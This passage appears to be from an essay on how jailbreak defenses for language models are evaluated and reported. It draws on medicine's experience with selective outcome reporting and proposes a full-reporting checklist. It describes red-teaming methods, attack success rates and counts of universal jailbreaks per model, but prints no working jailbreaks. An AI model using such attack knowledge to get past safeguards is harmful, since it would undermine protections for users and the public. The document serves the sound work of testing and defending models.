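The self-reminder, a short request for a model to answer responsibly, is a good test case because two of the 2026 comparisons of defenses measured it.

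| | *CASCADE* | Survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut in ASR | 18.1% | 31% and 91% |
| Models | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
| Attacks | 5 | 13 |

The numbers fail the first condition because they average over different attacks on different models. *CASCADE* also counts a request as broken if any of 5 to 80 tries succeeds, depending on the type of attack. One of its attacks got 36 tries and broke every request on both undefended models. If each try had an independent 50% chance of success and the self-reminder halved it to 25%, the attack would still break more than 99.99% of requests within 36 tries. *CASCADE* would then record almost no benefit, while a test with one try would record a 50% cut in attack success.

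The second condition is also unsettled. A reminder to answer responsibly probably changes how a model words its replies, so a judge may make different errors with the reminder than without it. The 18.1% and the 91% could both be right, although a reader who saw only those figures might think one of the papers had made a mistake.

Comparisons within each paper are more reliable. *CASCADE* scored the self-reminder and its computer-optimized alternatives, RPO and DPP, with the same judge and the same number of tries. The three texts could still affect the judge differently, but only a large difference in its errors could explain why the self-reminder reduced attack success so much more.

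## What medicine and psychology learned about selective reporting

A team that has scored a model's replies with three judges can look at all three results before deciding which one to put in the abstract. Medical researchers can do the same. A clinical trial may measure pain, blood pressure, side effects and survival, each at several times, and some of the results will be more favorable than others. Choosing which to publish or emphasize after seeing them is called selective outcome reporting. Medical researchers can measure how often it happens because there is a public record of what trial teams planned, which research on AI defenses lacks.

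### The plan beside the paper

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial, ideally before they enroll the first patient. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and since 2005 an international committee of medical editors has required advance registration for publication in its members' journals. Each entry has a date, and registries that meet the World Health Organization's standards keep the earlier versions, so a later edit doesn't hide the original plan.

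The trial's registry entry names a primary outcome and usually some secondary ones. Readers should judge the trial mainly by the primary outcome. Anyone can compare the registered outcomes with those in the published paper.

Suppose the team behind the invented defense had registered the mean ASR over all 12 cells as its primary outcome. The table shows how each kind of switch might look in the team's paper. The last column gives the share of studies with each kind of switch, which *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) calculated from dozens of earlier audits, nearly all in medicine.

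| Switch | What it might look like in the defense paper | Share of studies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome demoted | The mean ASR appears only as a minor result | 6% to 10% |
| Primary outcome omitted | The mean ASR appears nowhere | 6% to 12% |
| New primary outcome | The headline uses a harmfulness score that wasn't in the plan | 7% to 11% |
| Secondary outcome promoted | Attack 1 on Model A, planned as one cell of 12, becomes the headline | 4% to 6% |
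| Outcome re-timed | The plan gave the attacker 100 attempts, and the paper reports the ASR after ten | 6% to 16% |

One paper can contain several outcome switches. In a trial of ultrasound treatment for tremor, the registered primary outcome was the severity of complications. The published primary outcome was improvement in tremor after three months. The registry had listed improvement in tremor as a secondary outcome, with follow-up of about a year. Auditors coded this as an omission, a promotion and a change of timing.

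### How often outcomes change

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) covers 27 studies that compared registries with publications. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The share ranged from 0% in a study of 66 trials to 100% in a study of one trial. Among studies that used only outcomes registered in advance, the median was 41%, perhaps because outcomes registered late can already match the results.

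The 2023 analysis pooled 70 such comparisons, covering 6,314 studies, and found discrepancies in primary outcomes in 29% to 37% of studies and in secondary outcomes in 50% to 75%. Only 4% to 19% of papers with a discrepancy disclosed it.

A discrepancy doesn't by itself prove bias. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, and that readers need to know when the researchers changed it, why, and whether they had seen the results. The number of trials flagged for selective reporting also depends heavily on the auditor's rules. The paper cites two audits of stroke trials. One found selective reporting in 72 of 82 trials. The other searched for the plans of 600 trials, found 123, and judged six of those trials to be at high risk of bias in the primary outcome.

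Evidence that the switches favor good results is mixed. In a 2009 audit described by Prieto and colleagues, 19 of the 23 assessable switches favored a statistically significant result. The pooled estimate in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* is lower, at 49% to 66%, which doesn't rule out an even split. The same analysis found that studies with significant results were, if anything, slightly less likely to contain a discrepancy, though this finding comes from only seven audits.

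Comparing trial protocols with the published papers gives clearer evidence. In *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies that did this with protocols held by ethics committees or funders. The odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant outcomes as for the rest. For example, if researchers fully report half of their nonsignificant outcomes, an odds ratio of 2.7 means that they fully report 73% of the significant ones.

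The range comes from three groups of trials. Canadian trials gave 2.7 for benefit outcomes, and Danish trials gave 2.4 for benefit and 4.7 for harm. Australian trials gave 2.2, which isn't statistically significant on its own (interval 0.9 to 5.3). All three groups date from the 1990s, before journals required registration, but Prieto and colleagues cite a 2025 study of stroke trials with a similar result.

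Papers also reported harms less completely than benefits. In the Canadian trials, a median of 59% of harm outcomes were incompletely reported, compared with 31% of benefit outcomes. The nearest equivalent to these harms for a defense is false refusals, which few defense papers cover thoroughly.

Some studies are never published, and rejection by journals is seldom the main reason. In the groups of studies for which Dwan and colleagues had figures, between 63% and 100% of the unpublished studies had never been submitted to a journal. Researchers' reasons included null or uninteresting results. Similarly, when a machine learning team drops a failed defense without reporting it, the published literature contains no record of the attempt.

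### One trial under eight definitions

A paper that reports its registered outcome can still be selective if the plan was vague. Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, showed this with TRIGGER, a trial of two transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Doctors gave blood when a patient's hemoglobin fell below 10 grams per deciliter under the liberal policy, and below 8 under the restrictive one. The main clinical outcome was further bleeding.

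The phrase "further bleeding" leaves at least three choices open. It can include bleeding that never stopped, or only bleeding that stopped and started again. Doctors can count only bleeding they see directly, for instance through an endoscope, or also count bleeding they infer from symptoms. The count can end when the patient leaves the hospital or on day 28. Kahan and Jairath analyzed all eight combinations of these choices. An odds ratio below 1 favors the restrictive policy.

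| What counts as further bleeding | In hospital | Up to day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted, seen directly | 0.23 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.39 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Restarted, seen directly or judged from symptoms | 0.46 (*p* = 0.04) | 0.58 (*p* = 0.007) |
| Restarted or never stopped, seen directly | 0.54 (*p* = 0.18) | 0.50 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Restarted or never stopped, seen directly or judged from symptoms | 0.94 (*p* = 0.89) | 0.83 (*p* = 0.47) |

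Five of the eight results are statistically significant, so a researcher could have reported strong evidence for the restrictive policy or almost none from the same 936 patients. The trial's own definition gave an odds ratio of 0.50, near the middle, so there's no sign that anyone chose it for its result. All eight odds ratios favor the restrictive policy, and the 0.23 is based on only 17 patients who bled again, so some of the spread is probably chance.

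This was one small trial, but such loose definitions are common. *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 115 recent trials with bleeding as a primary outcome and found that their definitions of bleeding varied widely.

"Attack success rate" is at least as loosely defined as "further bleeding". The five automated judges that Huang and colleagues compared gave rates ranging from 0% to 92% on the same replies. Kahan and Jairath suggest that researchers publish the code that will turn the raw data into the outcome in advance. This would be easier for a defense paper than for a trial, since its scoring is usually done by a program already.

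### COMPare

Registries reveal switched outcomes only if someone compares the published trial with its registry entry. In the fall of 2015, a team based mainly at Oxford did this for every trial in five leading medical journals as it came out, and wrote to the journal whenever it found a problem. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report the results in *COMPare*.

All five journals were publicly listed as endorsers of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what a trial report should contain. Under CONSORT, researchers may change their outcomes after a trial has started if the paper declares the change and explains why. COMPare therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting.

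The team assessed 67 trials in six weeks, spending one to seven hours on each. Of these, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies that warranted a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%).

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
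| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The 87% isn't comparable with the 31% from the earlier audits, because COMPare also counted secondary outcomes. Researchers had planned an average of 12 of these per trial and reported 55% of them. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new. They left out at least one primary outcome in 13 trials (19%), a smaller share than most earlier audits would suggest.

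Journals that were more willing to publish correction letters did not report outcomes more reliably. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter. The two journals that accepted every letter published them as online comments and had the worst records, though they had only eight trials between them. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to send a letter and took an average of 150 days to publish one. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes.

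The editors' replies are perhaps more informative than the counts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although it is on the list of journals that endorse CONSORT. It added that interested readers could compare the plan with the paper themselves, though this takes several hours. Two journals blamed a lack of space for missing outcomes, but this seems inconsistent with the number of unplanned outcomes they printed.

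Editors at *Annals* made a better argument, writing that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already allows for this, as long as authors declare the change. The editors also said they trusted protocols more than registries, but none of the journal's five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. In April 2016 the journal started requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change the editors said they had planned before COMPare raised the matter.

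This account comes from one side of a bitter dispute. Goldacre and colleagues judged editors' objections to the team's work and rejected nearly all of them. But they published every coding sheet and acknowledge two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, both found through feedback. Editors may also have treated a coordinated campaign of near-identical letters differently from an ordinary complaint.

Journals could endorse the CONSORT checklist without enforcing it, so CONSORT's list of endorsing journals gave readers false reassurance. Machine learning conferences have checklists too. Bell and Kampman (2021) praise them in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* but note that their requirements are never binding.

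### CONSORT 2025 and the effect of guidelines

CONSORT dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is its latest revision and lists 30 items. It adds seven items, revises three and deletes one. A new section on open science covers where readers can find the registration, protocol, statistical analysis plan, data and code.

Several items bear directly on selective reporting. Authors should list important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give reasons. For each planned outcome, they should state exactly what they measured, when they measured it, how they expressed it for each patient, and how they combined results across patients. These details would have resolved much of the ambiguity in "further bleeding". For yes-or-no outcomes, they should report both the relative and the absolute effect, so "a 90% reduction"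 would have to appear with the absolute reduction of 54 percentage points.

The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, warns against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality. A paper can satisfy every item by honestly describing a bad trial. Enforcing the checklist is still up to the journals.

It is uncertain whether such guidelines improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. But more careful journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the endorsement caused the difference. Prieto and colleagues describe an audit of 39 trials on brain hemorrhage in which the trials met about half of the CONSORT items on average. Only one reported a change of outcome and the reasons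 for it.

### Registration and registered reports

Registration has a similar problem with compliance. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* looked at five psychiatry journals that required registration in advance. Of 181 trials subject to the rule, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered late, about half of them by a year or more.

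Trials registered in advance may switch outcomes less often. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined 216 cancer drug trials and found switches in 14% of those registered in advance and 24% of those registered late, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Company-funded trials also switched less often than nonprofit ones, so a commercial interest isn't a reliable warning sign, although companies may leave more of their bad results unpublished.

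Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease and found that null results became more common from 2000 onward. Before then, 57% of the trials had found a significant benefit. The timing fits the arrival of ClinicalTrials.gov, but it would also fit other changes in medicine over the same decades, such as better standard care that left less room for new treatments to help.

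Peer reviewers could catch switches before publication, but of the 676 people surveyed in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* who had recently reviewed a trial, only a third had checked the registry. Most of those who found a discrepancy mentioned it in their review. Sending reviewers the registry information had no detectable effect when researchers tested it in a trial, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*. *Discrepancy review* tested a stronger version, in which one reviewer is assigned to compare the paper with its registration.

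For a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before running the study, and the journal decides then whether to publish, so it can't reject the paper over a disappointing result. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. The registered reports scored much higher on rigor and overall quality, about the same on novelty and creativity, and no worse on any of 19 criteria. Registered reports also tend to have fewer positive findings. Because researchers choose whether to use the format, both differences may partly reflect who uses it and for which questions.

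### A survey and a badge

Psychology took up these reforms in the early 2010s, after many of its well-known findings failed to replicate. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. This suggests that the practice was ordinary among working scientists, though it doesn't mean that two thirds of the literature is selective, because the figure is a share of people and not of papers. Bell and Kampman propose running the same survey in machine learning.

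They also describe an inexpensive incentive, a badge that one journal began printing on papers whose authors shared their data. The proportion of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%. Attitudes to sharing were changing at the time, so a before-and-after comparison from one journal can't show that the badge caused the whole increase. The badge also rewards data sharing, which helps others find selective reporting but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

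### What carries over to defense papers

Preregistration works in medicine partly because trials are slow, expensive and hard to hide, so researchers can't quietly run one twelve times and register the best. A defense team can test 50 configurations in a week, register the best one, and run it once more. That registration would be practically worthless, even though it predates the final run. A preregistered plan for testing a defense is much use only if it involves something the team couldn't have tried in advance, such as requests that someone else writes after the registration date, or attacks by an outside group.

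Another difficulty is that attackers, unlike diseases, adapt to a published protocol, so a plan that lists every attack in advance commits the authors to a static test. They could instead register the attacker's access and budget, the judge, the rule for combining attempts and the false refusal rate, and leave the choice of attacks open. Following CONSORT's rule on declared changes, they should add any stronger attack they discover midway and say so, and explain why any planned attack is missing from the paper.

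No rule currently requires defense authors to preregister their studies. Registries such as the Open Science Framework accept plans from any field, and several machine learning workshops have taken only preregistered papers, so the main obstacle is a lack of demand. Some methods researchers also doubt that preregistration suits exploratory work such as tuning. Bell and Kampman answer that authors can register the range of settings they will search, or the procedure for choosing among them, and keep the exploration separate from the final test.

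The remedy in the bleeding table, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis, may carry over best. Researchers repeat the analysis under every reasonable set of choices and report all the results. With four judges and three rules for combining attempts, a team can score its saved replies in 12 ways without attacking the model again. Varying the temperature or seed takes more computation because the model has to generate new replies. Three temperatures and five seeds would bring the total to 180 results, and most teams would have to test only a sample of the combinations. Researchers can still be selective about which choices they consider reasonable, but that is harder to hide than picking one result.

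Defense researchers can also share their materials more easily. Trial data contains patients' records, while a defense and its code can usually be posted online, although working jailbreaks may be too dangerous to post in full. Others can find mistakes in shared code, like the one-line bug that Carlini fixed, but they can also repeat those mistakes without noticing. For that reason, Bell and Kampman want some replications to start from the paper alone, as psychology's large *Many Labs* project did, to test whether the conclusion holds when someone else makes the choices.

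With registered reports, reviewers could ask for a stronger attack on a defense before the researchers had spent their computing budget, and the paper would be published even if the defense failed. But the format adds a round of review before the experiments start, so developers might replace the tested models before the paper appears. It would probably work better for general questions, such as whether a type of defense survives adaptive attacks, than for testing a particular filter on a current model.

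Checking papers against their plans should take less time than it did in medicine. COMPare's members needed up to seven hours per trial because they had to match outcomes described in prose across several documents. A defense team could register its plan as a configuration file that lists the models, requests, judge and number of attempts. A conference could then automatically compare that file with the submitted code and ask the team about any differences before publication.

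## Writing a full report of a defense's effectiveness

Authors who want to report a defense's effectiveness in full can use at least five existing sets of instructions, from a conference, a government institute and three groups of researchers. Each set covers part of a full report, and only the conference's instructions are mandatory.

### What the existing proposals ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has required a checklist with every submission since 2021. Its question about error bars grew from one line to a long paragraph by 2024 (Recht, 2025, *Standard error of what now*). Authors now have to state which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist has no questions about attacks or the choice of baseline.

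One question on the current checklist comes close to covering omitted results. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs. In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) reprint the checklist with their answers, and their answer to this question says that they ran their automatic grader hundreds of extra times while developing it. But the question covers only the computing, so authors needn't say what the failed runs showed. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 language-processing conference, was better on this point because it included the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the method of choosing the best configuration. An honest answer would have revealed all twelve system prompts in the earlier example.

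Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason. *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the NeurIPS instructions, lists error bars being "too computationally expensive" as an acceptable reason. The jailbreak paper *VERA* gave almost the same reason.

In their March 2025 guidelines for papers on jailbreak attacks and defenses, Beyer and colleagues ask authors to use whole request lists instead of subsets, report uncertainty, state the attacker's budget, and separate attacks that get one try from attacks that get many. Researchers who propose a defense should always report false refusals next to the attack success rate, score replies with more than one judge, and check about 100 replies by hand.

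Small details of the setup can change the measured attack success rate (ASR). Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in six ways that a careful researcher might choose. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. Their recommendations don't include reporting how many versions of a defense its developers tried.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge in model reports, the documents that developers publish about the testing of a new model. The criteria include the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, a human score for comparison, and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. STREAM does not cover attacks by human testers. Its nearest equivalent is elicitation, the effort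 that evaluators put into getting a model to do its best. Weak elicitation makes a model look safe, just as a weak attack makes a defense look strong.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) describes a five-step process. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular re-tests, and decides whether all this is enough. The document also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review it. The five steps don't specifically address error bars or baselines.

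The fifth proposal comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must withstand a set of common jailbreaks when attackers ask for help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Attacks | Baselines | Variance | Omitted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
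| NeurIPS checklist | Authors who submit, though they may answer "no" | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Error bars, their source and method | Computing used on unreported runs |
| Beyer and colleagues | Nobody | Stated and equal budgets | Rivals under the same conditions | Intervals, larger lists, several replies per request | Whole lists instead of subsets |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Nobody | Elicitation only | Human scores or another comparison | Uncertainty and number of runs | Results under other test conditions |
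| AI Security Institute | Nobody | Stated threat actors; human and automated attacks as evidence | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Outside review of the evidence |
| Timm and colleagues | Nobody | A fixed pool of common jailbreaks | Defenses that other developers already use | Nothing asked of developers | Nothing asked of developers |

### Disclosing a result and achieving one

STREAM is a reporting standard, which sets out what a developer must disclose. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as readers can tell. FAR.AI's performance standard sets out what a system must achieve, and a developer could meet it without publishing anything.

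In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the main models of four companies with 1,500 jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an expert designed the other 500. The requests covered five fields, including biology, explosives and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
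|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fall short. The zeros are harder to interpret. By the rule of three, no successes among 1,000 random jailbreaks means that up to about 0.3% of the pool could still be universal, or some 300,000 of its more than 100 million combinations. This estimate is rough because the sampling wasn't perfectly uniform. All the attacks were also static. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later version because those cost much more to run, and they say that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security.

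The judge's errors make the test easier for a defense to pass than the 75% threshold suggests. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of a field's requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. It would have to work on about 98% to reach the threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably missed some jailbreaks, and reasonably argue that this doesn't change the ranking. But it does change what a pass means, and readers can work this out only because the report includes the error rates.

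Performance results are as open to best-case reporting as any other results. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. The developer could truthfully have announced a 100% reduction in universal biology jailbreaks, even though the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more, in the other four fields.

A fixed passing standard suits products already on sale better than it suits research. A defense for a small open model might fail the FAR.AI test and still be a real advance, so researchers should be expected to report its results in full rather than to pass the test. The UK principles take a middle course. The developer sets its own requirement and then has to show that the evidence meets it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds a worked example of such an argument.

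That works only if the requirement is specific, and companies have been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) found that five large developers had published fuller policies, but these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

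### How far developers and authors comply

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 with the criteria in STREAM. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so the comparison covers 23.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
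| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was met in part or in full by at least one report, so a developer could have improved its report a good deal by copying its rivals. For example, on a virology test that all three reports included, Google DeepMind alone gave confidence intervals but left out the human scores that the other two gave. No report met the remaining seven criteria. All three lacked, for example, a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion.

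The virology test also shows why such details matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers ran the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

The comparison is limited because the reports came out before STREAM and so weren't written to comply with it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings, although they sent the ratings to the companies for comment. It seems to them that reporting has become more detailed over time. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which give results by number of attempts, are consistent with that.

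*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticizes the same three companies more harshly. Developers use these tests to argue that a model isn't too dangerous, so the flattering result is a low score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, but the score rose to about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. Other researchers used better elicitation to raise the score on one set of cybersecurity tests that Meta had run from 5% to 100%.

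Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked" because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The main complaint doesn't depend on these examples. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but concluded that the model was below its threshold for high risk without explaining what score would have been too high. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in all three reports.

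For defense papers, the evidence on compliance is thinner, since a "yes" on the NeurIPS checklist is only the authors' own assessment.

### One abstract, written twice

The authors of the invented defense could summarize their results like this:

> We present a lightweight defense against jailbreaks. In tests on three models and four attacks, it reduces attack success by up to 90% while preserving performance on standard benchmarks.

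In the full version below, the false refusals, the number of versions, the attacker's limits and the judge's error rates are invented for this example, like the rest of the results.

> We present a defense against jailbreaks and test it on three models with four public attacks. The attacker can only send prompts, gets one attempt at each of 100 harmful requests, and does not adapt to the defense. Mean attack success fell from 41.7% to 27.5% over the 12 combinations of model and attack, and the median relative reduction was 15%. In the best case, attack success fell from 60% to 6% (95% interval for the 6%: 2.8% to 12.5%). The highest success rate with the defense was 49% (39% to 59%), and in three combinations the rate stayed the same or rose. The defense raised refusals of 500 harmless requests from 2% to 6%. Before running these tests, we tried 12 versions of the defense and chose one using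 50 separate requests. A language model judged the replies. When we checked 200 replies by hand, we found that it had missed 10% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 4% of the failed ones as successful, with similar error rates for defended and undefended replies.

Both abstracts are accurate, but the second is much more useful to a reader, and its length of about 165 words is normal. For example, a reader can use the judge's error rates to correct the reported results. The best result was probably a fall in attack success rate from about 65% to 2%, which is better than reported, and the highest remaining rate was probably about 52%. The reader also learns that false refusals tripled even though the defense was "preserving performance on standard benchmarks."

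The full version also makes clear that nobody tried an adaptive attack, which is the study's main weakness. A reviewer would probably ask for one. Authors may fear that admitting such a weakness will get their paper rejected, and they may sometimes be right. NeurIPS promises in its checklist to instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations. Its *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) also list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, so authors can still submit a paper about a defense that fails a good test.

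### The items in order

This list follows the order of the work, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does for automated tests of models. An author should fill in the first four items before the final run.

1. **Threat model.** What the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend, including the number of attempts.
2. **Main result.** The figure that will lead the abstract, with the rule for combining attempts.
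3. **System and requests.** Model versions, settings and system prompt; the harmful and harmless request lists, and how the authors chose them.
4. **Versions tried.** How many versions of the defense the authors tested, on which requests, and how they picked one.
5. **Baselines.** The undefended model, a cheap alternative and the strongest rival, with the tuning that each received.
6. **Attacks.** Every attack the authors ran, including any they dropped, and how they adapted at least one to the defense.
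7. **Judge.** The model and instructions, with error rates on hand-labeled replies with the defense on and off.
8. **Results.** Every cell before and after, as counts, with intervals and what they cover; then the median and the highest remaining ASR.
9. **Costs.** False refusals at the same settings, lost answer quality, delay and money.
10. **Changes and gaps.** Departures from the plan, missing cells, and anything withheld for safety, with the name of whoever checked it.

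The abstract comes last, and its main figure should be the one in item 2.

### Costs and objections

Strong attacks take a lot of computing, which is a serious obstacle to testing more requests, attacks or seeds. Beyer and colleagues put one widely used attack, GCG, at 256,000 passes through the model for each request at its default settings. Running it on 100 requests and three models, with and without a defense, would take about 154 million passes. But most of the list needs no further attacks. The authors already know how many versions they tried, and a test for false refusals needs only one reply per request.

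Testing in stages also saves money. Timm and colleagues first tried all 1,500 jailbreaks on 40 requests and dropped the jailbreaks that did badly. This first stage took 240,000 tests across four models, whereas trying every jailbreak on the full set of 360 requests would have taken 2.16 million.

Beyer and colleagues present several arguments against their own proposal. They say that larger test lists would exclude groups with small budgets and slow everyone else down, and that a small list is enough when an effect is large. They cite a study that convincingly showed very high attack success with only 50 requests. Recht makes a similar point about tests of ability, arguing that solving even one very hard problem is interesting and that error bars add little.

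In both examples, the goal is to show that something can happen. If an attack works on 50 requests out of 50, its true success rate is very likely above 90%, which is enough to show that the attack works. If a defense stops 50 out of 50, the attack could still succeed about 7% of the time, which is far too often for a claim of near-total protection. A small group can still publish a useful defense paper based on 50 requests if it reports the confidence interval and makes a weaker claim.

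Beyer and colleagues also respond to the point about budgets. They argue that when each paper uses its own small subset of requests, later researchers have to re-run every rival defense on their own subset, so the field as a whole spends more. They suggest that the makers of request lists publish a standard small subset for researchers who can't afford to run the full list.

Their other counterargument is that machine learning has advanced quickly despite flawed measures. Image generators improved enormously while researchers scored them with metrics that often didn't match human taste. This is less reassuring for defenses, because their failures are harder to see than a picture's and stay hidden until a capable attacker turns up. Beyer and colleagues attribute the lack of progress in defending image classifiers partly to faulty evaluations. They also suggest that language may be too ambiguous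 for a fully objective judge, which seems right and is a reason to publish the judge's error rates.

The page limit is a weaker objection to full reporting than it used to be, because the NeurIPS (2026) template excludes the checklist and technical appendices from the page count. But people who read only the abstract won't see results that appear only in an appendix, so the least flattering ones shouldn't be confined to it.

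A longer checklist may just lead authors to tick more boxes. Recht calls the NeurIPS checklist "ridiculous infantilizing boilerplate" and points out that authors must explain the assumptions behind their error bars but needn't release their code. Medicine's experience supports some of this skepticism, since journals endorsed CONSORT without enforcing it. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent rote answers by asking specific questions. For example, they ask about the question writers' expertise rather than whether a report describes how a test was made. Authors can still answer carelessly, but their errors are easier to catch when they must give a number instead of a "yes".

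In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht proposes replacing most such rules with a single norm of openness about code, data and models. For defense papers, that would probably achieve more than another question about error bars, since outsiders could run their own attacks and rescore the saved replies. But openness wouldn't be enough alone. If the authors tried eleven other versions, the released code may not show it, and companies are unlikely to release their best models.

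Most items in a full report are unlikely to help attackers, because nobody can build a jailbreak from a confidence interval or a false refusal rate. Access to items that might help them can be restricted. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, divides information about biological tests into what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Similarly, FAR.AI published its counts and methods but removed the details of successful jailbreaks. It offers the complete version to governments, developers and established security researchers on request.

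Developers can use the need to withhold sensitive details as an excuse to hide bad results. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out such details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party that vouches for them in the report, but the developer still controls the report. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also publishes its own assessment alongside the company's where disclosure is safe, to keep its findings from being quoted out of context.
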